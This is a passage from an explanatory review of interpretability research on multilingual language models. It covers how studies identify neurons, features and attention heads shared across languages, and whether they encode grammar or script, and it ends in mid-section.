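# Neurons shared between high-resource and low-resource languages in multilingual language models

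## Neurons, languages and the tests for sharing

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. It learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, which is rarely balanced across languages. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports that English made up 89.7% of the training text of LLaMA-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, while Chinese made up 0.13% and Indonesian 0.03%. LLaMA-2 can still answer questions in Chinese and Indonesian, and much of the factual content of those answers presumably comes from English documents.

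One explanation is that the languages use some of the same parts of the network. Researchers have looked for these parts among its neurons, the network's small computing units. A neuron is shared if it is active in more than one language, or if the model needs it for more than one. If the neurons a model uses for facts and refusals learned mostly in English are also used for Swahili or Bengali, speakers of those languages benefit from English data. Otherwise, each language needs its own data, and most languages have very little.

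### What counts as a neuron

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Most studies of shared neurons examine the feed-forward block.

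A neuron in that block has two sets of weights. The first is an incoming vector $k_i$. The neuron multiplies it entry by entry with the token's vector $x$, adds up the products, and passes the total through an activation function $f$. The result is one number, the neuron's activation $a_i$. The second set is an outgoing vector $v_i$, which the neuron adds to the block's output in proportion to its activation. Leaving out constant terms, the whole block is a sum over its neurons:

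$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading this as a kind of memory, in which $k_i$ is a key that matches some pattern in the input and $v_i$ is the value that the block retrieves. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same sum to study what each value vector stores. For example, suppose the input is (1, 2) and the activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron with the key (1, 1) has a match of 3, so it adds three times its value vector to the output. A neuron with the key (1, −1) has a match of −1, so it adds nothing.

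A neuron "fires" on a token when its activation is above zero. With the simple activation function in the toy case, a neuron contributes to the output exactly when it fires. Many newer models use smoother functions that let small negative values through, so a neuron that does not fire can still affect the output. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose negative activations distinguish English from other languages. Counting only positive activations misses this difference.

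Other studies define a neuron differently. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, count any single row or column of a weight matrix, in both attention and the feed-forward block. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, count only rows of the query, key and value matrices in attention and columns of its output matrix. The query and key matrices determine which tokens draw on which others, the value matrix determines what passes between them, and the output matrix writes the result back. These keys and values are unrelated to the feed-forward keys and values above. Zhang, Xie and colleagues chose attention because they wanted to study how a model routes information, and they regard the feed-forward block as a store of facts.

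A row of an attention matrix has no activation function, so it cannot fire in the sense above. Both groups therefore measure how much removing the row changes the model's internal or final output. Percentages from different studies cannot be compared directly, because 1% of feed-forward units and 0.13% of all rows and columns are fractions of different totals.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

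A high-resource language has a lot of text in a model's training data, and a low-resource language has little. The simplest measure is the language's share of the training text, so the label depends on the model as well as the language. Chinese makes up 0.13% of LLaMA-2's training text, but Tang and colleagues list its share as 18.13% for BLOOM, an openly available model whose makers aimed for a more even mix of languages. Japanese makes up 0.10% of LLaMA-2's text and none of BLOOM's.

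Researchers disagree on which languages count as high-resource or low-resource. Zhao and colleagues treat Chinese as high-resource and Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic and Swahili as low-resource. Zhang and colleagues place Chinese outside the high-resource group, alongside Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classifies languages by their share of training text and uses Japanese as a low-resource target, along with Hebrew, Tagalog and Swahili.

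The confusion extends beyond neuron studies. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers and found limited consensus on what the term means. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, counted 1,073 languages that computational linguists have called low-resource or something similar, with from a few hundred to more than a billion speakers. They also scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 by the text collections, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts available for each. Japanese, Arabic and Mandarin all rank in the top twenty, though each is classed as lower-resource in at least one of the neuron studies just mentioned. Of the 8,168 languages, 73.6% score below 10, and more than half of those score zero.

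A gain reported for "low-resource languages" in this literature may be a gain for Japanese. Even Swahili and Nepali have more resources than most of the world's languages. Neither would count as low-resource under one convention that Massoud and Ahmadi describe, which reserves the label for languages outside the roughly 100 that the main web crawls and translation services support. Applying results about shared neurons to most of the world's languages is therefore extrapolation.

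### Four claims behind the word "shared"

To call a neuron shared between English and Swahili can mean any of the following:

- The neuron fires on text in both languages.
- The model needs the neuron in both languages, in that it does worse in each without it.
- The neuron encodes the same thing in both languages.
- Training the neuron on English text improves the model in Swahili.

Each claim in the list is more useful than the one before it, but doesn't follow from it. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of tokens in both English and Swahili, but its value vector is close to zero, or a second neuron supplies nearly the same vector whenever the first one does. An experimenter could then remove the first neuron without any visible effect, so it isn't necessary for either language even though it fires in both.

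If the neuron has a large value vector and no substitute, removing it hurts both languages. The model might still need it for different reasons in each, since it might fire on legal vocabulary in English and on past-tense verbs in Swahili. Researchers use the term polysemanticity when one neuron responds to several unrelated patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists it among the field's foundational concepts.

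Finally, suppose the neuron responds to the names of rivers in both languages, so that it does encode the same thing. An English river name reaches it as the vector (1, 0), a Swahili one as (0, 1), and its key is (1, 1), so its activation is 1 for both. Training on English text typically shifts the key toward the English input, for instance to (1.5, 1). The activation for English then rises to 1.5, while the activation for Swahili stays at 1. A change to the value vector would affect both languages, but it would help Swahili only if Swahili needed the same correction. How much of the training carries over to Swahili depends on which weights change and on how similar the two inputs are when they reach the neuron.

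Researchers test the four claims with different experiments. To find neurons that fire in two languages, Xu and colleagues listed the neurons that fire most often in each language and kept those on both lists, which they call overlap neurons. This procedure doesn't remove neurons that fire often on any text. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) bears on whether different languages need the same neurons. It uses only English prompts to identify 3,000 neurons for each factual relation (a type of fact, such as which company makes a product). Switching off a relation's neurons lowered accuracy on that relation in nearly all of the five other languages tested. To test for shared content, *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) scores each neuron on how well it predicts a given concept in each language, then correlates the scores between languages.

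The evidence on training is mixed. Zhao and colleagues trained only the neurons that their test had tied to Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili, using 400 Wikipedia documents in the language concerned. The average score over four kinds of task rose in each language, for example from 15.1 to 16.9 in Swahili. English rose as well, from 41.1 to 44.6, although the documents contained no English training set, while training randomly chosen neurons left it at 40.8. So training can carry over even through neurons that carry another language's label. (The test asks only whether a neuron matters for every document in a language. It does not require that the neuron be idle in English.)

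In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit. They taught Llama 3.1 a reasoning task from English examples, updating its English neurons, its Hindi neurons or both, and then tested it in Hindi. Accuracy was 74.9% in all three cases, against 75.0% for the ordinary version, and updating random neurons gave similar results. This is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks, because the attention layers were also trained in every version, and that alone may have been enough to learn the task.

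### Switching neurons off

The usual way to test whether a neuron is needed is to deactivate it, which is also called ablation or masking. The experimenter sets the neuron's activation or its weights to zero, runs the model again, and compares the scores. A lower score in a language is evidence that the model was using the neuron for that language.

Any damage to a network might lower its scores, so most studies also switch off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons as a control. Switching off neurons tied to a language can do far more damage than switching off random ones. Zhao and colleagues had Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, summarise news in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Its average score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, was 26.6 with all neurons on and 26.7 with a random 0.13% switched off. When they instead switched off the same number of neurons tied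 to the language, the score fell to 0.37 and the model no longer produced meaningful text.

A random control, however, can't show what the chosen neurons are important for. Most randomly picked neurons matter little for anything, so if removing the chosen neurons does more damage than removing random ones, they are important, but possibly because all processing depends on them. To tie a set of neurons to one language, an experimenter has to show that the model still works in other languages without them. A claim that two languages share neurons requires a loss in both, which is harder to distinguish from general damage.

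If a neuron normally sits at some other value, setting it to zero can also put the network in an unfamiliar state instead of removing the neuron's information. For this reason, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* substitutes the neuron's average activation in the other languages. Mondal and colleagues doubt that zero really switches a neuron off. In their tests, zeroing language neurons made the model noticeably worse at predicting text but lowered Llama 3.1's score on the reasoning task by at most 1.5 points. Question-answering scores fell more. Zeroing neurons chosen by the entropy method below cut exact answers from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese.

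Two measures of damage recur in this research. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position $t$,

$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t\right)$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as picking at random from four equally likely options. If deactivating neurons lowers that probability to one tenth, perplexity rises to 10. It is safest to compare perplexity before and after deactivation within one language, because models split different languages into tokens of different sizes.

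Researchers measure safety by attack success rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model fulfils instead of refusing. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, use another language model to judge each answer, in their case OpenAI's GPT-4o. A lower rate usually means a safer model, but a model too damaged to write a coherent sentence will also have a low rate, because it can't fulfil the harmful requests.

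### Language activation probability entropy

Much of the later work on large models either adopts or challenges the method that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. They wanted to find neurons specific to a particular language, so their score tests for the absence of sharing.

The method begins with firing rates. Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through a model and recorded, for each feed-forward neuron, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which it fired. Call this activation probability $p^k$. Dividing each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates over all languages gives shares $q^k$ that add up to one. The score is the entropy of those shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread:

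$$q^k = \frac{p^k}{\sum_j p^j}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k q^k \ln q^k$$

LAPE (language activation probability entropy) is zero if a neuron fires in only one language. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron fires equally often in all of them. Three invented neurons in a model with four languages illustrate the scale.

| Firing rates in four languages | Shares after division | LAPE |
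|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.484, 0.484, 0.016, 0.016 | 0.84 |
| 0.8, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.930, 0.023, 0.023, 0.023 | 0.33 |

The division removes information about how often the neuron fires overall. Rates of 0.04, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 also give a score of 0.33, though that neuron rarely fires in any language. Tang and colleagues therefore set a minimum firing rate in addition to selecting the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, with 70 billion weights, a neuron had to fire on more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language, and it counted as specific to every language where it did.

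Mondal and colleagues point out that the score also depends on which languages the experimenter includes. For example, a neuron that fires on 80% of tokens in both Hindi and Urdu and on 2% in other languages would score 0.33 when measured on English, French, Chinese and Hindi, and would look like a Hindi neuron. If Urdu replaced French, the score would be 0.81.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, the method identified about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons as "language-specific". The counts for the seven languages tested add up to about 34,500, so each of these neurons belonged to about 1.5 languages on average. English had 836, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues suspect that a dominant language needs few neurons of its own.

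They then set the selected neurons to zero, one language at a time. In LLaMA-2, perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons were off, and the same pattern appeared in BLOOM and several other models. They also had GPT-4 grade the 70-billion-weight model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. These are the grades for four of the languages:

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
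|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Switching off a language's own neurons hurts that language most, and switching off random neurons does little. But removing the Spanish neurons hurts French almost as much as removing the French ones. Kinship between languages doesn't explain all of this spillover, since switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.49. How far the result extends beyond writing is disputed. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) found that masking LAPE-selected neurons in a smaller LLaMA-2 barely changed its scores on multiple-choice tests.

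The selected neurons cluster at the two ends of the network. The second of the 80 layers has about 7,000 of them and the last four have more than 1,000 each, while layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each. Tang and colleagues also compared the model's internal vectors for translations of the same text and found them most alike in the layers where language-specific neurons are scarce. They infer that the early layers convert each language into a common form and the last layers convert it back. The middle of the network is therefore the natural place to look for shared neurons. However, a high LAPE score shows only that a neuron fires about equally often in every language, not that it is shared in any other sense.

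Chinese and Japanese were the clearest case of two languages sharing neurons. About 25% of their neurons were the same, and switching off either set damaged both languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* describes a similar group in Llama-3.1-8B, found by comparing the full range of activations. Overriding just 232 shared neurons multiplied perplexity on Wikipedia text by about 3.5 in Chinese and 2.5 in Japanese, whereas overriding the neurons assigned to Chinese alone had almost no effect on Chinese. Tang and colleagues attribute the overlap to the characters that the two writing systems share. Deactivation cannot confirm this, because switching off the neurons would make the model worse in both languages whether they detect characters or encode grammar or meaning.

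## Whether overlapping neurons encode grammar or script

Chinese and Japanese have very different grammars, so shared characters are a plausible reason for the overlap neurons that Tang and colleagues (2024) reported. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) had earlier proposed in *Same Neurons, Different Languages* that models share neurons for grammar. On their hypothesis, the neurons that mark a noun as plural or a verb as past tense are the same in many languages, even if those languages share no words.

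If shared neurons encode grammar, a model can apply what it learned about plurals from English to a low-resource language. If they encode script, how much that language benefits from the model's English training depends on which alphabet it uses.

### Neurons that predict a grammatical category

Stańczak and colleagues studied three encoder models, Google's m-BERT and the base and large versions of Facebook's XLM-R. All three are small and old by today's standards. An encoder turns each word of a sentence into a vector but doesn't generate text. In this study, a neuron is one entry of the vector that the last layer produces for a word, not a feed-forward unit. m-BERT has 768 of these neurons.

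The sentences came from 43 languages, and linguists had labelled the words for 14 grammatical categories, including number, gender, tense and case. For each language and category, Stańczak and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the word's vector. A probe for number in Russian, for example, has to tell singular from plural. To prevent the probes from memorising words, they put all forms of a word in either the training data or the test data, never both.

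An ordinary probe uses every neuron at once, so it doesn't reveal which ones matter. This probe treats the set of neurons in use, $C$, as unknown. Its prediction of a label $\pi$ from a vector $h$ is an average over all possible sets:

$$p(\pi \mid h) = \sum_{C} p(\pi \mid h, C)\, p(C)$$

With 768 neurons there are $2^{768}$ sets, too many to add up, so the training procedure samples sets and gradually favours the ones that predict well. A step-by-step search then builds the final list, starting with the neuron that best predicts the label on test words and repeatedly adding the one that most improves the prediction, until the list has 50 neurons.

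The overlap between two languages is the share of these 50 neurons that appear on both lists. Two lists of 50 drawn at random from 768 neurons would share about 3.3 on average (50 × 50 / 768), or 6.5%, so a small overlap could be due to chance. Stańczak and colleagues used a permutation test to estimate how often random lists would overlap at least as much as the real ones. They also used a stricter significance threshold, because testing hundreds of language pairs would otherwise produce many false positives.

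On average, about 20% of the neurons overlapped, three times the overlap expected by chance in m-BERT. The table shows the share of language pairs with statistically significant overlap for seven of the categories.

| Category | Language pairs | m-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
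| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Aspect | 153 | 3% | 10% | 9% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

Most language pairs fail the test for most categories, partly because the threshold is strict. With 666 pairs to compare, two languages that share ten of their 50 number neurons would probably fail, although ten is well above chance. Overlap is also generally lower for categories with more possible values, which makes sense because there is no obvious way to match the cases of a language that has two with those of a language that has fifteen. Number and person are exceptions.

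Overlap was also more likely between languages of the same genus, a group of close relatives such as the Baltic languages. This isn't evidence for grammar over script, because close relatives often share an alphabet and many words as well as grammar.

The more text a model was trained on in a language, the more that language's neurons overlapped with those of other languages. Stańczak and colleagues describe the correlation as very high. They think more data produces better representations, which are therefore more entangled across languages. If so, low-resource languages share the least, although they have the most to gain from sharing. But the correlation could also come from the probe. If a model's vectors for a language are poor, the probe will pick the 50 neurons for that language less reliably, and that alone would lower the overlap.

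Stańczak and colleagues also conclude that overlap falls in the larger model. They suggest that a small model has to reuse neurons because it has no room for separate ones. Their significance tests are more mixed. From XLM-R-base to XLM-R-large, the share of pairs with significant overlap fell in 11 of the 14 categories but rose steeply for number and part of speech, which have the most pairs. Across all 3,196 comparisons, about 14% were significant for m-BERT, 30% for XLM-R-base and 42% for XLM-R-large. Some drop in raw overlap is also expected because the large model's vectors are longer, with 1,024 entries, so random lists would share only 2.4 neurons on average.

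This method does not show that the models use the neurons, because later computation may ignore the information a probe finds in a vector.

### Causal tests of shared grammar

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) intervened on models to find the parts used for subject-verb agreement, the rule that turns "I speak" into "he speaks". They tested 29 languages on six models from five families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. All six models generate text and are newer than m-BERT and XLM-R. Verbs change with the subject in 24 of the languages, such as Spanish, Russian, Hindi and Urdu, but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. English is in between, because only the third person singular has its own ending.

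This study examines attention heads, not neurons. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head can carry the subject's identity to the place where the model chooses the verb's ending.

The Spanish verb *meter* ("to put") becomes *meto* after *yo* ("I") and *metes* after *tú* ("you"). The model splits both forms after *met*, so it only has to predict *-o* or *-es*. Gidi and colleagues ran the model once with each pronoun, then repeated the *yo* run with the output of a single attention head copied from the *tú* run, a technique called activation patching. If that head carries information about the subject, the model's prediction should shift towards *-es*.

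Let $\Delta$ be the model's raw score for *-es* minus its raw score for *-o*. The head's effect is the fraction of the gap between the two runs that patching closes:

$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{yo}}}{\Delta_{\text{tú}} - \Delta_{\text{yo}}}$$

If $\Delta$ is 4 with *tú*, −4 with *yo* and −2 after patching, $M$ is 2/8, or 0.25.

Doing this for every head gives a map of the heads that matter for agreement in a language. Among languages with agreement, the average correlation between two maps from the same model was 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which persons were compared and in which direction. Heads in the top 20 for two languages also distributed their attention similarly in both across the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt (average similarity 0.93).

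All the prompts follow one template, which could make the maps look alike for reasons unrelated to grammar. Languages without agreement provide a check, because their prompts share that template. For this comparison, Gidi and colleagues used a second measure, the change in the correct ending's score alone, because a Swedish verb has no competing form. In every model family, the maps for languages with agreement resembled one another more than they resembled the maps for languages without it. In all six models, the English map became more similar to those of the languages with agreement exactly when the English verb takes an *-s*.

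Script doesn't predict this pattern. Swedish, Danish and Norwegian use essentially the same alphabet as Spanish and German, so heads that tracked script should have grouped all five languages together.

This is causal support for a broader version of the 2022 hypothesis, in which models reuse components for the same grammatical operation. It doesn't confirm the claim about neurons, because Gidi and colleagues left out the feed-forward blocks. They also used artificial conjugation prompts and kept only examples that the model got right. Their correlations ignore the sign of each head's effect, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another would count as a match.

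Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) came closer to the neuron-level claim in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They point out that intervening on a single polysemantic neuron often disturbs unrelated concepts, so they used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activations and is often easier to interpret than a neuron.

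The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a probe on the middle layer and listed the 32 features with the greatest effect on it. Up to half of the features were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. These include Arabic, Hindi and Russian, which use different scripts, so the feature isn't tied to one script.

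Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the probes' accuracy in Llama 3 to 61% on average, which is close to guessing. Removing only the quarter of these features that mattered in the most languages cut it to 64%. So the probes relied mostly on a small set of widely shared features. But the probes are separate classifiers, so their lower accuracy doesn't show that the model itself would make grammatical mistakes.

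A translation experiment is better evidence that grammatical features are shared across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues set one feature for tense, number or gender to an artificial value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed that property of the translation and rarely affected the other two. For some concepts one feature wasn't enough, and the values needed were often far outside the normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. All four languages use the Latin alphabet, so the experiment can't show that these features are independent of script.

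### Hindi and Urdu

Hindi and Urdu are a better test of the two hypotheses than most language pairs because their everyday grammar is nearly the same, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script. In both languages, "boy" is *laṛkā* and "boys" is *laṛke*, written लड़का and लड़के in Hindi and لڑکا and لڑکے in Urdu.

If the neurons for number encode grammar, those that distinguish *laṛke* from *laṛkā* in Hindi should do the same in Urdu. The two lists of 50 should then share far more than three neurons, and deactivating the shared neurons should damage plurals in both languages. Writing the Hindi sentence in Latin letters should activate mostly the same neurons. If the neurons encode script, Hindi should overlap more with Marathi, which is also written in Devanagari, than with Urdu, and writing Hindi in Latin letters should activate a different set of neurons.

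Hindi and Urdu are an imperfect test of whether overlapping neurons encode grammar or script. Karne (2026) notes in *One Language, Two Scripts* that the two differ in vocabulary and that their scripts don't map cleanly onto each other. Low overlap could therefore come from different words rather than different scripts. Changing the script of a single language avoids this problem.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, studied two Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion weights. They used LAPE to select feed-forward neurons that fire mainly for one language or a few, and applied a similar procedure to sparse autoencoder features. They then repeated the selection on altered text. In one experiment they converted Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese and other languages to Latin letters, with and without accent marks.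 In another they kept the script but shuffled the words of each sentence.

Overlap here is the Jaccard similarity, the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Between a language's native script and its romanized form, overlap averaged about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. Between the original text and the same text with its words shuffled, it was about 0.60. Romanized text had almost no overlap with English, so Latin letters didn't make the models process Hindi as English.

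In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose to about 0.3 in the middle layers for neurons but stayed low in all layers for features. Shuffling also affected the features of several Latin-script languages more than it affected their neurons. It had little effect on languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, presumably because their characters identify the language in any order.

The recent figures look low next to those in the 2022 study partly because the two studies measure overlap differently. If two lists of 50 neurons have ten in common, Stańczak and colleagues count an overlap of 20%, while the Jaccard similarity is 10/90, or 0.11. Roughly the same amount of overlap therefore served as evidence of sharing in the 2022 study and of separation in the recent one. The recent result is striking because it compares a language with itself, and the same Hindi sentence in two scripts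 might be expected to share far more neurons than two different languages do.

One objection is that the models may not understand romanized text. Verma and colleagues tested this by having the models translate into English and scoring the results for similarity to a reference translation. Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 on Russian in Cyrillic and 0.67 on romanized Russian, so it understood both. The score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese. The objection therefore doesn't hold for Russian, but the low overlap for Japanese may largely reflect the model's failure to understand the romanized text.

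A bigger limitation is how the neurons were chosen, since LAPE may well discard a neuron that marks plurals in every language. Verma and colleagues therefore show that neurons which distinguish languages depend heavily on script, but not that neurons for number or tense do. None of the studies discussed here ran the direct test, which would be to find the neurons for number in Hindi, deactivate them, and check whether the model still handles plurals in Urdu and in romanized Hindi.

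Even within this selection, some units show signs of encoding grammar. The units that remained selected after romanization were the best predictors of a language's family, syntax and sound system.

In one intervention, Verma and colleagues replaced the activations of selected neurons on Hindi text with their average values for English. Doing this to neurons selected only in Devanagari raised perplexity 7.7-fold in Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity fell by about 70%, but only because the model had switched to English, which it predicts more easily. For neurons selected in both scripts, perplexity rose by only 5% to 6% in both Llama models, but more than doubled in Gemma-2-2B.

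Their paper concludes that text generation depends most on neurons that are still selected when the surface form of the text changes. In the Llama models, the romanization results point the other way, since script-bound neurons mattered more for Hindi. The shuffling results fit the conclusion better. Zeroing the neurons selected for both normal and shuffled Hindi raised perplexity 2.8-fold in the smaller Llama model and 4.3-fold in the larger one. But the smaller model also began to mix Devanagari and Latin letters within single words, which suggests that neurons selected regardless of word order can still encode script.

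### One language in two everyday scripts

Hindi romanized by a conversion program is unusual text, so the experiment changes both the script and how familiar the input is. Serbian avoids this problem because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne first compared 30 sentences in the two scripts, using all active sparse autoencoder features of the Gemma 3 models, not only the language-specific ones. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. It rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

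Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, repeated the comparison with 300 sentences in the 27-billion-weight model. These are the average similarities:

| What changes | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (an English sentence and its paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
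| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |

Script matters least here. An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one scored 0.13, so much of the overlap in the last row comes from meaning. Neither study removed any features, so the results are evidence of which features are active, not of which ones the model needs. They also don't isolate grammar, because the two Serbian versions share both meaning and grammar.

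These results can be reconciled with those of Verma and colleagues if models process much of the content in common and handle script separately. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) provides some causal evidence for this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the internal vectors for Hindi and Arabic sentences in native script became easy to distinguish from those for the same languages in Latin script mainly in the later layers. Copying the outputs of just five attention heads, most of them in late layers, from a run in Devanagari made the model answer romanized Hindi prompts in Devanagari. Choosing the output script therefore seems to be a fairly separate step. This is also consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that language-specific neurons cluster near the first and last layers.

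Even so, shared features fire less reliably in a rarer script. Karne checked whether features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase also fired on the Serbian translation, written in Latin and in Cyrillic letters. At layer 16 of 62, they failed to fire in about 21% of cases in either script. By layer 53, they failed in 26% of cases in Latin and 35% in Cyrillic. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the Serbian Cyrillic one. Karne suspects the training data is the cause. Serbian accounts for less than 0.3% of pages in a large public web crawl, and by one estimate only about 30% of Serbian usage is in Cyrillic.

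## Neurons active in all ten translations of a sentence

Karne's Serbian test compared the features that fire on a sentence with those that fire on its translation. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Sharing Matters*, using feed-forward neurons and ten languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese and Chinese. When they switched off the neurons that fired in every language, the model's accuracy collapsed in all the languages they tested.

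### Four types of neuron

The method starts from one input, such as "The capital of France is", and its translations. A neuron's type depends on how many of these versions it fires on:

- An all-shared neuron fires in every language.
- A partial-shared neuron fires in at least two languages but not in all of them.
- A specific neuron fires in exactly one language.
- A non-activated neuron fires in none.

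The "partial-shared" type is broad, covering neurons active in two to nine languages. Wang and colleagues look only at the last token of the input, because that is where the model predicts its answer.

Requiring a neuron to be active in all ten translations is a stricter test of sharing than comparing its firing rates across languages, as Tang and colleagues did. A neuron that fires on 60% of tokens in each of ten languages has the highest possible LAPE score. But if it fired independently in each translation, it would be all-shared for only 0.6% of inputs ($0.6^{10}$). To be all-shared more often than that, it has to respond to something the translations have in common.

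Most of the experiments use BLOOMZ-7B, a version of BLOOM with about 7 billion weights that was fine-tuned to follow instructions. It performed three tasks:

- In the inference task, the model reads a statement that it should take as true, then judges whether a second statement is true, false or inconclusive. This test set has no Portuguese, so it covers nine languages.
- In the fact task, the model completes sentences about capital cities.
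- In the editing task, the prompt contains a made-up fact in one language, and the model has to use it to answer a question in another.

All-shared neurons were much more common in the inference and editing tasks than in the fact task. They made up as much as 30% of a layer in the inference task but less than 1% of the upper layers in the fact task, where more than 20% of neurons were partial-shared. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning uses more all-shared neurons, while recalling facts relies more on neurons tied to some of the languages.

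I'd be cautious about that conclusion, because the prompts for the three tasks end differently.

The inference prompt ends in a question mark and the editing prompt in "Answer:", whereas the fact prompts end in a word from the language being tested, such as "is", "es" or "est". A neuron that responds to question marks will fire in every language that uses them. Wang and colleagues suspect that final punctuation explains why nearly 99% of neurons stay inactive in BLOOMZ's first layer in the inference and editing tasks. The difference between the reasoning and fact tasks may therefore be partly due to whether the prompts end in punctuation or a word.

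They compared how many of the partial-shared neurons that fire in German also fire in English, French, Russian and Vietnamese, and found that sharing doesn't fully follow the similarity between languages.

### Types change from one input to the next

A neuron that is all-shared for a sentence about France may not be all-shared for one about Japan. Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron kept its type across the whole test set of capital-city prompts. Even among non-activated neurons, the largest group, fewer than 10% stayed inactive for every input.

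The check is very strict because a single exception disqualifies a neuron. A neuron that kept its type on 90% of inputs would have only about a 0.5% chance of keeping it on 50 inputs in a row. Some neurons could therefore still be all-shared on most inputs, but the result rules out a large, fixed set of neurons that fire in all ten languages regardless of the sentence.

"All-shared" thus describes what a neuron does on one input, and the label can change with the input. A list of all-shared neurons from one set of sentences may not apply to another, which is a problem for anyone trying to train or protect "the shared neurons" to help a low-resource language. Lists based on firing rates avoid this problem only by averaging over many inputs, so they can show which neurons often fire in both English and Thai, but not whether those neurons fire on the same sentences.

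### Two measures of a neuron's influence

A neuron can fire in every language and still have little effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues use two scores to estimate its influence. The contribution score is the neuron's share of everything that its feed-forward block writes. With $a_i$ for the activation and $v_i$ for the value vector, as before,

$$C_i = \frac{|a_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert}{\sum_j |a_j|\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

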